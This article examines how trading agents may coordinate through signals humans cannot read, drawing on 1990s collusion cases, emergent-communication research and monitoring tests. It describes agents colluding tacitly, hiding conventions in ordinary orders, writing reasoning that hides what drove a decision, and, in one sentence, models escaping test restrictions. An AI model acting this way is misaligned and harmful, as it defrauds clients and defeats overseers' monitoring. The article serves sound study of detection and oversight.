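# Monitoring automated trading systems whose signals humans cannot read

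## How signals between trading systems become unreadable

Automated trading systems are programs that send orders to financial markets without a person approving each one. Many follow rules that a programmer wrote and can explain, while others learn their behaviour from data. In *Monsters in the deep?* (May 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (the body that watches for threats to the UK financial system as a whole), warned that such AI agents may develop their own communication. He argued that people generally cannot interpret this communication, so any risk arising from it is difficult to monitor and control.

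Hall reached this claim through an imaginary trading program called Flo, which makes money by predicting what other traders will do. Its developers train it in a market alongside other learning programs, so each program learns partly from how the others behave. When the same programs meet repeatedly, the most profitable strategy is often to cooperate until a rival stops cooperating. Hall treated the resulting collusion as a case of emergent communication, in which learning agents develop their own signalling conventions. He added that agents can influence how other agents learn, which is one reason he wanted firms to keep stress testing them after launch.

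Hall was describing possible future systems, "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today". The Dutch markets regulator had recently surveyed proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money, and Hall noted its finding that they used machine learning widely but mostly in simple statistical forms. He gave no example from a real market of a signal that nobody could interpret. His argument also needs evidence for one of its steps, because whoever supervises the system may be unable to read a signal but still be able to see what it does to prices.

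### Orders, learning agents and collusion

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, usually with a quantity and a price limit. A quote is a standing offer to trade. A market-maker, a firm that makes money by being ready to trade with anyone, might offer to buy a bond at 99.95 and sell it at 100.05. When a buyer and a seller both accept the quote, the market-maker keeps the difference of 0.10, called the spread. Competitors who see the quote can react to it, so a quote can be a signal just as a message can. "Signal" here means anything one trading system does or sends that changes what another does.

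Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. In trading, the reward would typically be profit, perhaps with a deduction for risk. Developers choose the reward, and the program learns the behaviour through training. In a neural network, that behaviour is spread across the weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, and isn't written in any line of code.

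*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. A trading version could read the news, call a pricing tool and submit an order, writing out its reasoning as it went. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, already lists such programs in its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as "trade execution agents", which analyse markets, generate strategies and execute transactions under varying degrees of human oversight. The term "trading agent" covers both reinforcement learners and language models with tools, provided the program chooses its own trades.

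Two market-makers collude explicitly if they tell each other to keep the spread at 0.10 when competition would push it to 0.04. They collude tacitly if they keep it at 0.10 without communicating, because each has learned that narrowing its spread prompts an immediate response from the other and reduces both their profits that month. Clients pay the same 0.10 either way, but tacit collusion involves no agreement for an investigator to find, so the only evidence is the quotes.

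### Five kinds of unreadable signal

Emergent communication is one of at least five ways a signal can become unreadable to humans, and all five could occur in trading. The examples below are invented.

- A convention that machines learned: two programs share a data channel, and after long training the value 7 makes the receiving program hold back its sell orders, though nobody ever gave 7 a meaning.
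- A private convention placed in ordinary messages or orders: one program sends an order for 5,013 shares, and a partner program treats the final 13 as a request to stay out of the closing auction.
- Trades that inform others with no message sent: a market-maker's program widens its spread, and a rival's program, which has learned what usually follows, widens its own.
- Reasoning text that does not reflect the computation behind it: an agent writes that it sold because of a weak earnings forecast, when a change in a rival's quote produced the decision.
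- Latent messages, which carry information between models as activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally) instead of words: a research model hands an execution model a block of several thousand numbers where an analyst would have written a recommendation.

If machines learned the convention, no person has ever known the code, so there is nobody to question about it. With a private convention, a reader has no reason to look further because the order or message makes complete sense on its face. Reid and colleagues include both problems among the failures they examine in language-model agents generally. They describe the first as communication that drifts beyond human legibility and the second as "steganographic" coordination, which agents hide inside innocent-looking content.

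The widened spread is a real price at which anyone may deal, with nothing hidden in it, and its effect on the rival shows only in the pattern of responses over many rounds. Misleading reasoning text differs from the other signals because its usual reader is the overseer, not another trading agent. It is on the list because a firm may rely on that text to explain everything else its agent does, whereas a latent message provides no text to rely on.

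These problems differ from plain overload. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) works with data sets of 1 billion rows a day, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). A person reading one row a second would need more than thirty years to finish a single day's data. Speed has a similar effect. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, that firms cannot realistically count on a person to review everything an agent does. She told the audience afterwards that such review does not suit the speed of agentic trading, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*.

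But each of those billion rows is readable, so an investigator can go through one suspicious minute slowly and use software to search the rest. Reading slowly doesn't help with the order of 5,013 shares unless the investigator already suspects that the last two digits carry a meaning. Real cases can combine the two problems, with a private convention hidden among millions of ordinary orders.

### What the firm, the venue and the regulator can see

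The firm that runs a trading agent can examine it most closely. If it built the agent, it has the weights, the prompts (the instructions and documents that a language model receives) and the logs of inputs and outputs. Many firms have less because they buy their AI from outside suppliers. In the Bank of England's joint survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), these suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems with the highest materiality, as Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A firm that rents a language model over the internet may have every prompt and order but no access to the weights.

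A firm can hold a model's weights without understanding them. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private body led by market participants. Its paper *AI in Trading* (2026) concedes that firms may not always be able to trace an advanced model's output back to particular inputs. It recommends that they put more effort into monitoring outputs and into controls outside the model, such as price collars, which block orders too far from the market price, and caps on order size and on the firm's total position. These controls limit how much money an agent can lose, but they would let the order for 5,013 shares through because its price and size are unremarkable. FMSB also calls for detective controls, which look for prohibited patterns of behaviour. These have a better chance of catching coordination, at least where somebody has defined the pattern.

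A trading venue, such as a stock exchange, sees less of each agent but more of the market. It receives its members' orders, changes and cancellations, including orders that never lead to a trade, and knows which member sent each one. It does not see what those members do elsewhere or the model that produced an order. The regulator has the widest view because it can combine reported trades and orders from many firms and venues. But the reports record only what a firm did, so the regulator must ask the firm why.

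In a hypothetical case from FMSB, two large dealers independently deploy reinforcement learning agents to make markets in the bonds of mid-sized companies. Each agent adjusts its own spreads, order sizes and quotes with little human input, and the two operate on overlapping venues. Suppose both settle on wide spreads. Each dealer can inspect its own agent and finds a program that learned to quote profitably. The venue sees two members quoting alike, which also happens when members respond sensibly to the same news. The regulator can confirm the pattern across venues. But none of them can routinely examine both agents together, which they would need to do to establish whether one is responding to the other.

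FMSB considers collusion between such agents "in principle not different" from collusion between two human traders. That seems fair as a description of incentives, but it understates how much harder collusion between agents is to prove. An investigator can interview two traders and read their messages, but cannot find a statement in a set of weights to question anyone about. FMSB also expects that coordination among AI systems would probably depend on objectives that reward it. Hall disagreed, citing simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which agents that pursued only profit arrived at collusive strategies without any priming. If Hall is right, a firm cannot rule out collusion by confirming that its agent's objective is only profit.

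### How much trading firms delegate to AI in 2026

Professional trading firms mostly do not let AI agents decide trades. Breeden told the Sintra forum in June 2026 that they mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and warned that this "could change quickly". Her evidence was the FMSB review, published in February, which found no AI that faces the market with full autonomy. FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading applications and described autonomous interaction between AI systems as "not yet a reality in financial markets". It found that AI in trading is most often a small module within a larger system, for example one that forecasts volume or recommends a venue. These observations come from discussions with FMSB's own members, who have some interest in describing their controls as adequate, and Breeden's remark is not independent evidence for them.

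The Bank and the FCA published better figures in their October survey. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI. The detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), and describe only those firms. About 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, even with planned deployments included. These percentages count a small broker and a global bank equally, so they cannot show what share of trading volume an autonomous agent might handle.

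Reports from November 2026 describe financial firms limiting their use of AI agents. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网, which was relaying the *Financial Times*. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. US banks have barred outside agents from client accounts and are restricting their own, as the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος relays from Reuters in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). The banks acted after experimental OpenAI models escaped their test restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They are giving agents fewer credentials and access to fewer systems. This is sensible protection against a break-in, but it would do little about an agent that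 signals through orders it has permission to send.

Learning programs can also influence prices with little autonomy. FMSB's review includes an illustrative currency dealer that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the prices it shows to clients, within limits that people set and supervise. A rival's program could learn from those quotes and respond to them. Firms may not be well placed to notice this. The Bank's survey found fewer controls on customer and market conduct, which includes price manipulation, than on any other area, according to *AI trong ngành tài chính* on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới.

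Retail brokers have moved much faster than the banks. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) cites an industry count of at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, when no regulator had written rules aimed at the practice. Since March, eToro has let investors delegate trades to their own agents in funded sub-accounts with a fixed budget. Robinhood later introduced separate accounts for agents. The sums in any one account may be small, but the arrangement weakens the closest of the three views. When a client brings the agent, the broker receives its orders, but the prompts and written reasoning stay with the client or the company that supplies the model.

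## Human precedents: coded bids, fare codes and avoided price ticks

People have also signalled to each other through the systems they trade on. Economists and US investigators documented in detail three cases from the 1990s, involving bidders for radio spectrum, airlines setting fares, and dealers quoting share prices. Overseers could read the bids, fares and quotes, yet the fare and share-price signals continued for years before anyone acted.

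### Licence numbers in the last digits of bids

Between August 1996 and January 1997 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 local markets. Firms could bid on many licences at once, in rounds, until nobody raised a bid. After each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name, so a firm could see which rival had outbid it and respond by bidding on any other licence that the rival wanted.

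Bidders in the FCC's spectrum auctions could choose any whole-dollar amount above a minimum. The last three digits of a bid of several hundred thousand dollars cost almost nothing, and some firms used them to signal a market's number. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, call this code bidding. One of their examples is a contest between USWest and McLeod for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378.

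| Round | Bidder | Licence | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod | Rochester | $795,000 |
| 59 | USWest | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | USWest | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | USWest | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | USWest | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

McLeod had held the high bid for Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000 since round 24. When USWest outbid it there with a figure ending in 378, McLeod could infer that USWest was punishing it for competing in Rochester. McLeod then bid $58,000 more than before to recover Waterloo and tried once more for Rochester. USWest used the same ending in Marshalltown, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

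Unusual final digits are not enough to show that a bid contains a code. In the same auction, 1,551 bids ended in the digit 1, probably to beat a rival by a dollar, and NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature. To recognise a code, a reader had to know the market numbers and which bidders were competing for which licences. The FCC and the Department of Justice noticed the codes during the auction, but finding out how common they were took a systematic search.

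Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Department, ran a program over all 23,157 bids. It was a statistical screen, a filter that picks out suspicious cases for a person to check. The program kept a bid if it met three conditions:

- The bidder had shown no interest in that market during the previous ten rounds.
- The rival it displaced had itself displaced the bidder from some other licence in the previous two rounds.
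- The bidder had also bid for that other, contested licence within two rounds.

From round 40 onwards, the screen returned 559 candidates. The two economists checked them by hand and discarded ambiguous ones, such as a single attack with no follow-up. They confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with coded digits and 14 without. The sender won the licence it wanted within five rounds in 12 of the 23 coded bouts and 7 of the 14 uncoded ones, so in this small sample retaliation worked about as well without the code.

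Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. They paid $2.52 per person covered on the licences open to firms of every size, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Part of that gap came from Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimated prices of $3.06 for the signallers and $4.41 for the others.

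Cramton and Schwartz found a much smaller shortfall when they looked only at licences that firms had won by signalling. Those licences sold for a total of $12 million to $18 million less than forecast, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They argue that this understates the damage, because the threat of retaliation can also keep prices down on licences where nobody has to carry it out. That is plausible, but the six firms may have differed from their rivals in other ways that also lowered what they paid. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial and make no claim about what any bidder intended.

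### What a menu of nine bids can still carry

The FCC announced a $650,000 fine in 1997 for Mercury, one of the six firms, and changed the way firms entered bids so that they no longer chose the digits. Under the new system, click-box bidding, the FCC calculated an increment for each licence and bidders chose how many to add, from one to nine.

The two designs differ in how much information a single bid can carry. A choice among N values can carry at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Three free digits allow 1,000 values, or about 10 bits, which is enough to identify one of 493 markets (about 8.9 bits). A menu of nine bids carries at most about 3.2 bits, which is too little to identify a market in a single bid.

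Three successive menu choices would be enough to spell out a number, since they allow 729 combinations (9 × 9 × 9), but the firm would have to make large bids that it might then have to pay. On a standing bid of $287,000 with increments of 10%, each step up the menu adds $28,700, and the highest option costs $229,600 more than the lowest. Changing three free digits added at most $999 to a bid.

However, the menu restricts only the amount of a bid. A firm still chooses which licence to bid on, and a choice among 1,479 licences can carry up to 10.5 bits of information, slightly more than the three digits did. A retaliatory bid needs to convey far less, because the rival already knows which licence the two are fighting over. NorthCoast and another bidder, NextWave, were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid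 for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000 and let NorthCoast have Canton. NorthCoast's bids usually ended in 011, so those digits added nothing to the threat.

Firms could adapt in this way before the rules changed. AT&T used a code bid early in the auction and then retaliated without codes, perhaps because codes were more likely to attract the FCC's attention. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, publicised work by Gregory Rose, who used the Cramton and Schwartz method to search more than 16,000 bids in a later spectrum auction for signalling and retaliation. Rose's allegations are weaker evidence than the 1996 data, but they concern behaviour that a menu would not prevent.

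Cramton and Schwartz recommended more competition as a further safeguard. For the licences reserved for small firms, where more bidders competed, bidders who signalled paid almost the same average price as those who didn't.

### Airline fares that nobody could buy yet

The airlines signalled through a database they owned. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) collected fares from nearly every US domestic airline and sent the changes, at least once each weekday, to the airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. In December 1992 the Department of Justice sued ATP and eight airlines, alleging that the airlines had used the database to fix prices from at least April 1988.

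According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), the airlines relied mainly on three pieces of information attached to a fare. The first ticket date was the day a fare was due to go on sale, and the last ticket date was the day an existing fare might end. A footnote designator, such as "A" or "32", identified the footnote that held these dates. Airlines could change or withdraw the dates whenever they liked.

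An airline that wanted higher fares would file them with a first ticket date two weeks ahead. Nobody could buy at those fares yet, so the airline lost no customers to cheaper rivals. The other airlines could file the same increases, propose different ones or add more routes. The airlines kept postponing the date until all significant competitors had filed the same fares for the same day. An airline showed that fares across many routes belonged to a single proposal by giving them the same designator.

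Airlines could also agree to end one discount in exchange for the end of another. Suppose airline A offered a cheap fare on a route that mattered to airline B. B would file a similar cheap fare on one of A's profitable routes, with a last ticket date a few days away and a designator it used for nothing else. A could accept by putting the same last ticket date on its own discount, so that both cheap fares would expire together.

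Travel agents saw fares for one route at a time and could not see the designators, while the airlines had software that sorted every change and showed which ones were linked. Only someone with the whole data set and the tools to search it could read the signal. The Department interpreted the filings as a sequence of proposals, counter-proposals and punishments that ended in identical fares. It pointed out that the dates changed too often to help customers plan, which might otherwise have been an innocent reason to announce a price rise early.

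The case ended in consent decrees, settlements that a court can enforce, and the airlines that settled did not admit the allegations. The court entered the decree for United and USAir in November 1993. A notice in the Federal Register (1994) describes a similar ten-year decree for the remaining airlines, which also restricted what ATP itself could distribute. The United and USAir decree imposed these limits:

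- The airlines could not use first ticket dates, so every fare they published had to be on sale already.
- They could use last ticket dates only on new promotional fares, normally ones that they had advertised to the public with that date.
- They could not use empty footnotes, or several designators for identical footnotes.
- Fare codes could describe only the class of fare and its conditions. An airline could not, for example, insert a rival's initials.
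- They could not file a fare solely to communicate a plan, such as a higher fare that was otherwise identical to a cheaper one still on sale.

The FCC reduced the number of amounts a bidder could enter, whereas the decree mostly removed information that customers had no use for. Removing information suits a database full of legitimate detail, but somebody has to judge what each field is for. The decree also left airlines free to respond to each other's actual prices. An airline could still raise a fare and wait for rivals to follow, but it now risked losing passengers while it waited.

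There is less evidence on whether the limits held. The 1994 decree was slightly looser, as it allowed last ticket dates through ATP in some circumstances where the earlier one did not. The Department of Justice's page for the *Final Judgment* lists a related 2004 case against American Airlines, but the listing alone does not establish that American had resumed signalling.

### The share prices that Nasdaq dealers avoided

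On Nasdaq, then the second-largest US stock market, the pattern was in which prices dealers avoided, rather than in spare digits or extra fields. Dealers quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 actively traded stocks and found that odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, were almost completely absent in 70 of them, including Apple. Without odd eighths, the best buying and selling prices had to be at least 25 cents apart. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the prices were one eighth apart.

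Each quote was a genuine price, so an observer had to count quotes to notice that odd eighths were missing. If dealers used odd and even eighths equally often and independently, the chance of twenty consecutive even-eighth quotes would be about one in a million. Real quotes are not independent, so Christie and Schultz also had to test innocent explanations. Neither trading activity nor the theory that coarse prices make negotiation easier explained the pattern.

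Several national newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in these stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. The paper examined individual dealers only in Apple and Microsoft, where virtually all of them switched together.

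Some economists still doubted that the dealers had colluded. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the missing quotes to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whether or not it quotes the best price. The dealer fills the order at the best price anyone is showing, so it has little incentive to improve its own quote. But that weak incentive would not have disappeared overnight in May 1994. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, also found 67 stocks whose dealers began using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The change often took a single day and came with large changes in spreads.

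Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, looked at stocks that left Nasdaq for other exchanges. Spreads fell immediately where Nasdaq dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not where they had used them. Barclay was a paid consultant to investors suing the dealers, which is a reason for some caution, though his result agrees with the other evidence.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the dealers' rule in a 1996 report. A dealer whose buying and selling prices were 75 cents or more apart was expected to quote only in quarters of a dollar, while one with a narrower spread could use any eighth. Before May 1994, more than 80% of domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier were quoted in line with this rule, including stocks for which it allowed odd eighths. Among the roughly 1,900 stocks priced above $10,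 dealers avoided odd eighths in about 78%.

The SEC also found that dealers sometimes harassed or refused to trade with colleagues who broke the convention. It did not claim that the dealers had all met and agreed to the convention, but argued that it harmed investors either way. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which both owned and policed Nasdaq, knew of evidence of the convention by 1990 but did not investigate properly. The SEC attributed much of the NASD's weakness to the dealers' influence over it, so the NASD's lack of independence was a bigger obstacle than any difficulty reading the signal.

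The NASD accepted a censure without admitting the findings and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. A settlement in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) prohibited 24 firms from agreeing to follow the convention or harassing anyone who ignored it. Each firm had to record and listen to its traders for 3.5% of their working hours, with a limit of 70 hours of monitoring a week.

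The SEC's investigation also led to new order-handling rules, which Nasdaq phased in from January 1997. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) describe the most important change, which added the prices dealers posted on private electronic trading networks to Nasdaq's public best quote. This addressed a practice reported by the Department of Justice, in which dealers who would not show eighths on the Nasdaq screen traded in eighths with each other. The effect of these remedies is hard to judge because quotes in the best-known stocks had changed two years before the settlement.

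### What learning programs would not leave behind

Statistical screens would work on machines too. The spectrum auction screen used only who bid, where and when, and a trading venue holds the equivalent records for its members' orders. Bidders who could not discuss a code in advance needed one their rivals already knew, so they used the FCC's own market numbers, which made the codes easier to find. Programs that train together could develop a private convention that doesn't rely on publicly known numbers. A search for such numbers would miss it, but a screen for retaliation could still detect its effects.

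Confirming what a screen finds would be much harder. After the Nasdaq study, the Department of Justice's investigation took two years and involved more than 350 formal demands for information, over 225 depositions and about 4,500 hours of recorded calls. It found that firms taught new traders that quoting certain stocks in eighths was unprofessional, and that those who did it might be told, "You're spoiling it for everybody." This evidence of motive helped distinguish a convention from a common response to costs. Two reinforcement learners would produce no such conversations, and their developers' documents may show no intention to collude.

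People also stop when they fear being caught, as the Nasdaq dealers apparently did after newspapers reported on them. A reinforcement learner that responds only to market data would continue until its operator retrained it or switched it off, and the operator would first have to work out which behaviour to change. Regret audits, which check whether a different pricing rule would have earned a firm more, need no evidence of motive, though the law may still require an agreement. The Nasdaq settlement barred any finding of a violation "based solely on parallel conduct". If two programs only reacted to each other's quotes, such a clause would exclude most of the evidence an investigator could collect.

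## Negotiating programs whose English drifted

Unlike the spectrum bidders, learning programs can develop a code from symbols that start with no meaning. They can also start with English and move away from it, as in an experiment at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to bargain in English over how to divide a few objects. When two programs learned from each other at the same time, their wording diverged from human language.

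### Dividing books, hats and balls

Each negotiation covered a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the objects, which added up to 10 points for the whole pool. The two sides exchanged messages and then separately recorded who would get what. If the records conflicted, or the two sides gave up without a deal, both scored zero.

In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to a program, and everything else was worth nothing to it. It offered a person the ball and asked for the rest, including four books. When the person refused, it conceded the books and kept the hats, which earned it all 10 points and left the person with 6. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which a program acted as if a worthless item had value so that it could concede the item later. The program's English was readable throughout, but a reader could not easily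 tell from its first message which items were worth points to it.

The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between paid workers and trained the programs in two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The program learned to predict the next word that people had written. It produced fluent English but was too willing to compromise.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The program practised against another program, with the points it won as its reward.

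The score in the second stage depended only on the objects a program obtained, not on its grammar. If one program writes "hats hats me" and its partner, which gets points only for books, lets it have the hats, both score well. Training then makes the first program more likely to repeat the phrase and the second more likely to respond in the same way, even if a person wouldn't understand the phrase. Lewis and colleagues don't describe this mechanism, but it follows from how they rewarded the programs.

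To prevent the drift, the researchers stopped updating the partner program after the imitation stage. Because the partner could not learn new phrases, the learning program did best with wording close to what people had used. The researchers also added one round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

With these safeguards, the learning program averaged 7.1 points against the fixed partner's 4.2, and its predictions of human wording became only slightly worse. But the fixed partner gave in more easily than people did. In conversations with people, the program reached a deal 67% of the time, compared with 77% for the version trained only to imitate people, because people often preferred no deal to giving in.

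The June 2017 paper describes an ordinary training problem and its solution. Lewis and colleagues wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they changed the training and continued the experiment. They did not claim that the drifted wording was a working code, but some news stories later that year said Facebook had shut the programs down out of fear because they had invented a secret language.

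### How two symbols acquire a meaning

An invented signalling game shows how a working code can form. One program (the sender) can see whether a large sell order is about to arrive. It sends a 0 or a 1 to a second program (the receiver), which either withdraws its quotes or keeps them. Both programs earn a point if the receiver withdraws its quotes when a large sell order is coming or keeps them when none is. The two situations are equally common, and neither symbol has a meaning at the start.

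Each program starts with a weight of 1 on every option and chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight. Whenever a choice leads to a point, the weight on that option rises by 1.

1. A sell order is coming. By chance, the sender sends 1 and the receiver withdraws, so both earn a point. The sender will now send 1 before a sell order with probability 2/3, and the receiver will withdraw after a 1 with probability 2/3.
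2. Before the next sell order, the chance of a point is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2), or about 61%. It was 50% at the start.
3. In a calm period, sending 1 now earns a point only a third of the time, because the receiver tends to withdraw. Sending 0 still earns a point half the time, so 0 gains weight faster.
4. Each success makes the same choices more likely, until 1 reliably means "sell order coming" and 0 means "calm".

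If the sender had happened to send 0 in the first round, the same arithmetic would have favoured the opposite code. Either code earns a point in every round, provided both programs use it:

| Points per round | Receiver withdraws after 1 | Receiver withdraws after 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses 1 for a sell order | 1 | 0 |
| Sender uses 0 for a sell order | 0 | 1 |

Once the programs have settled on a code, neither can gain by switching alone, so any convention that both follow is an equilibrium, as Denamganaï (2026) notes in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, citing the philosopher David Lewis. The choice of 1 rather than 0 to mean a sell order is arbitrary, so an outsider cannot work out what the signals mean from knowledge of the market.

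An outsider who could see both the symbols and the sell orders would soon work out this code by counting. But ten situations and ten symbols allow 3,628,800 equally good codes (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1), and the sender may be reporting something that no outsider can observe. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) proposes software that extracts recurring patterns from such messages, and notes that researchers have not yet extensively studied how to interpret them.

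### Messages that nobody acts on

A message can clearly reveal what its sender will do without affecting anyone else. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two properties that communication requires. Positive signalling means an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means an agent's behaviour changes because of another agent's message.

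Suppose program A sends a 1 before it sells and a 0 before it buys. The records show that program B sold in 40 of the 50 rounds in which it received a 1, but in only 10 of the 50 in which it received a 0. B appears to be following A's instructions. However, both programs see the same price feed, and both tend to sell when prices fall. To find out whether B is listening, an overseer reruns every round with the message swapped and everything else unchanged:

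| Rounds | Message B receives | Rounds in which B sells |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with falling prices | 1, as sent | 40 |
| The same 50 | 0, swapped | 40 |
| 50 with rising prices | 0, as sent | 10 |
| The same 50 | 1, swapped | 10 |

B's trades don't depend on the message, so there is positive signalling without positive listening. An investigator with only the original records could easily have mistaken this for coordination.

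Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern in programs trained by reinforcement learning. Two agents saw a new table of payoffs each round, exchanged symbols and then chose their actions. The researchers measured speaker consistency, which is zero when a message carries no information about the sender's next action. In the smallest games it averaged 0.202. When they made the messages useless by replacing each one with a random message before delivery, it was still 0.198.

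The correlation arose because each agent used one network to choose both its action and its message, so information about the intended action leaked into the message. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. The messages were also of little use to the receivers, which could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

Correlation can also miss messages that do affect the receiver. Suppose B responds to a 1 by buying when it holds too little stock and selling when it holds too much. Averaged over many rounds, its trades would look unrelated to the message, although the message influenced every one. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message within each situation and measuring how the receiver's choice changes. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. They warn against blanking messages out, because a network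 may react to the unfamiliar input even if it never used the messages.

This kind of test requires a working copy of the receiving program and a record of its inputs. The firm that runs the program may have both, but a trading venue normally has neither. Denamganaï's replay test applies the same idea to language-model sellers.

### Whether self-interest produces a code

Hall worried about programs that pursue their own profit, but the two programs in the signalling game shared every point. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether self-interested agents would also learn to use a channel with no built-in meaning.

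Cao and colleagues had two agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, with each agent knowing only its own values for the items. The agents alternated for four to ten turns, with the limit drawn at random so that neither could save an unfair offer for a known last turn. They had up to two channels, one for proposals, which were binding if accepted, and one for non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. When the proposal channel was closed, each agent still made proposals and could accept the other's without seeing them.

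Self-interested agents earned only their own points, while prosocial agents earned the sum of both sides' points. The table gives the average share of the best possible joint score over 20 training runs.

| Agents | Symbols only | No channel | Proposals and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The symbols did not help the self-interested agents. They mostly repeated one symbol, and the two sides took turns getting everything. But they learned to bargain when they could see each other's binding proposals.

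The prosocial agents used the symbols to share information. The agent that moved second described its values, and the other used them to work out a good division. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the second agent's hidden values from the messages and the pool of items, with 81% accuracy against 20% by chance. In a further experiment, five agents each learned to communicate with the same partner, and each pair used the symbols differently, so a dictionary for one pair would have been little help in reading another pair's messages.

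These results are evidence against the idea that profit-seeking agents will use any spare channel they are given. They fit earlier economic theory, which predicts that messages with no direct effect on payoffs convey nothing once the parties' interests diverge far enough. But the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, and Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated play might change the result, because an agent could then punish a partner whose messages did not match its proposals. Trading programs do meet repeatedly. Two market-makers that would both profit from a wider spread also share more interests than two agents dividing a fixed pool.

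Trading programs might not need a separate channel to communicate, either. When prosocial agents had only proposals and a full ten turns, they did better than agents with no channel. Cao and colleagues thought this suggested that the agents were slowly learning to pass information through their proposals, as bridge players do through their bids. Trading programs could use orders and quotes in the same way.

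### Language models that learn together

Those experiments date from a time when agents had to build a language from nothing or learn a little English from a few thousand conversations. The lack of a common language may have held back the self-interested agents of 2018, but current language models start with one and benefit from using it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared pairs of language models that negotiated with and without free conversation, and found that conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% under competitive conditions.

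Further training can still pull language models away from English. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates must identify an imposter who is killing them. The players discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. Training rewarded the crewmates for winning and penalized them for departing from the original model's wording.

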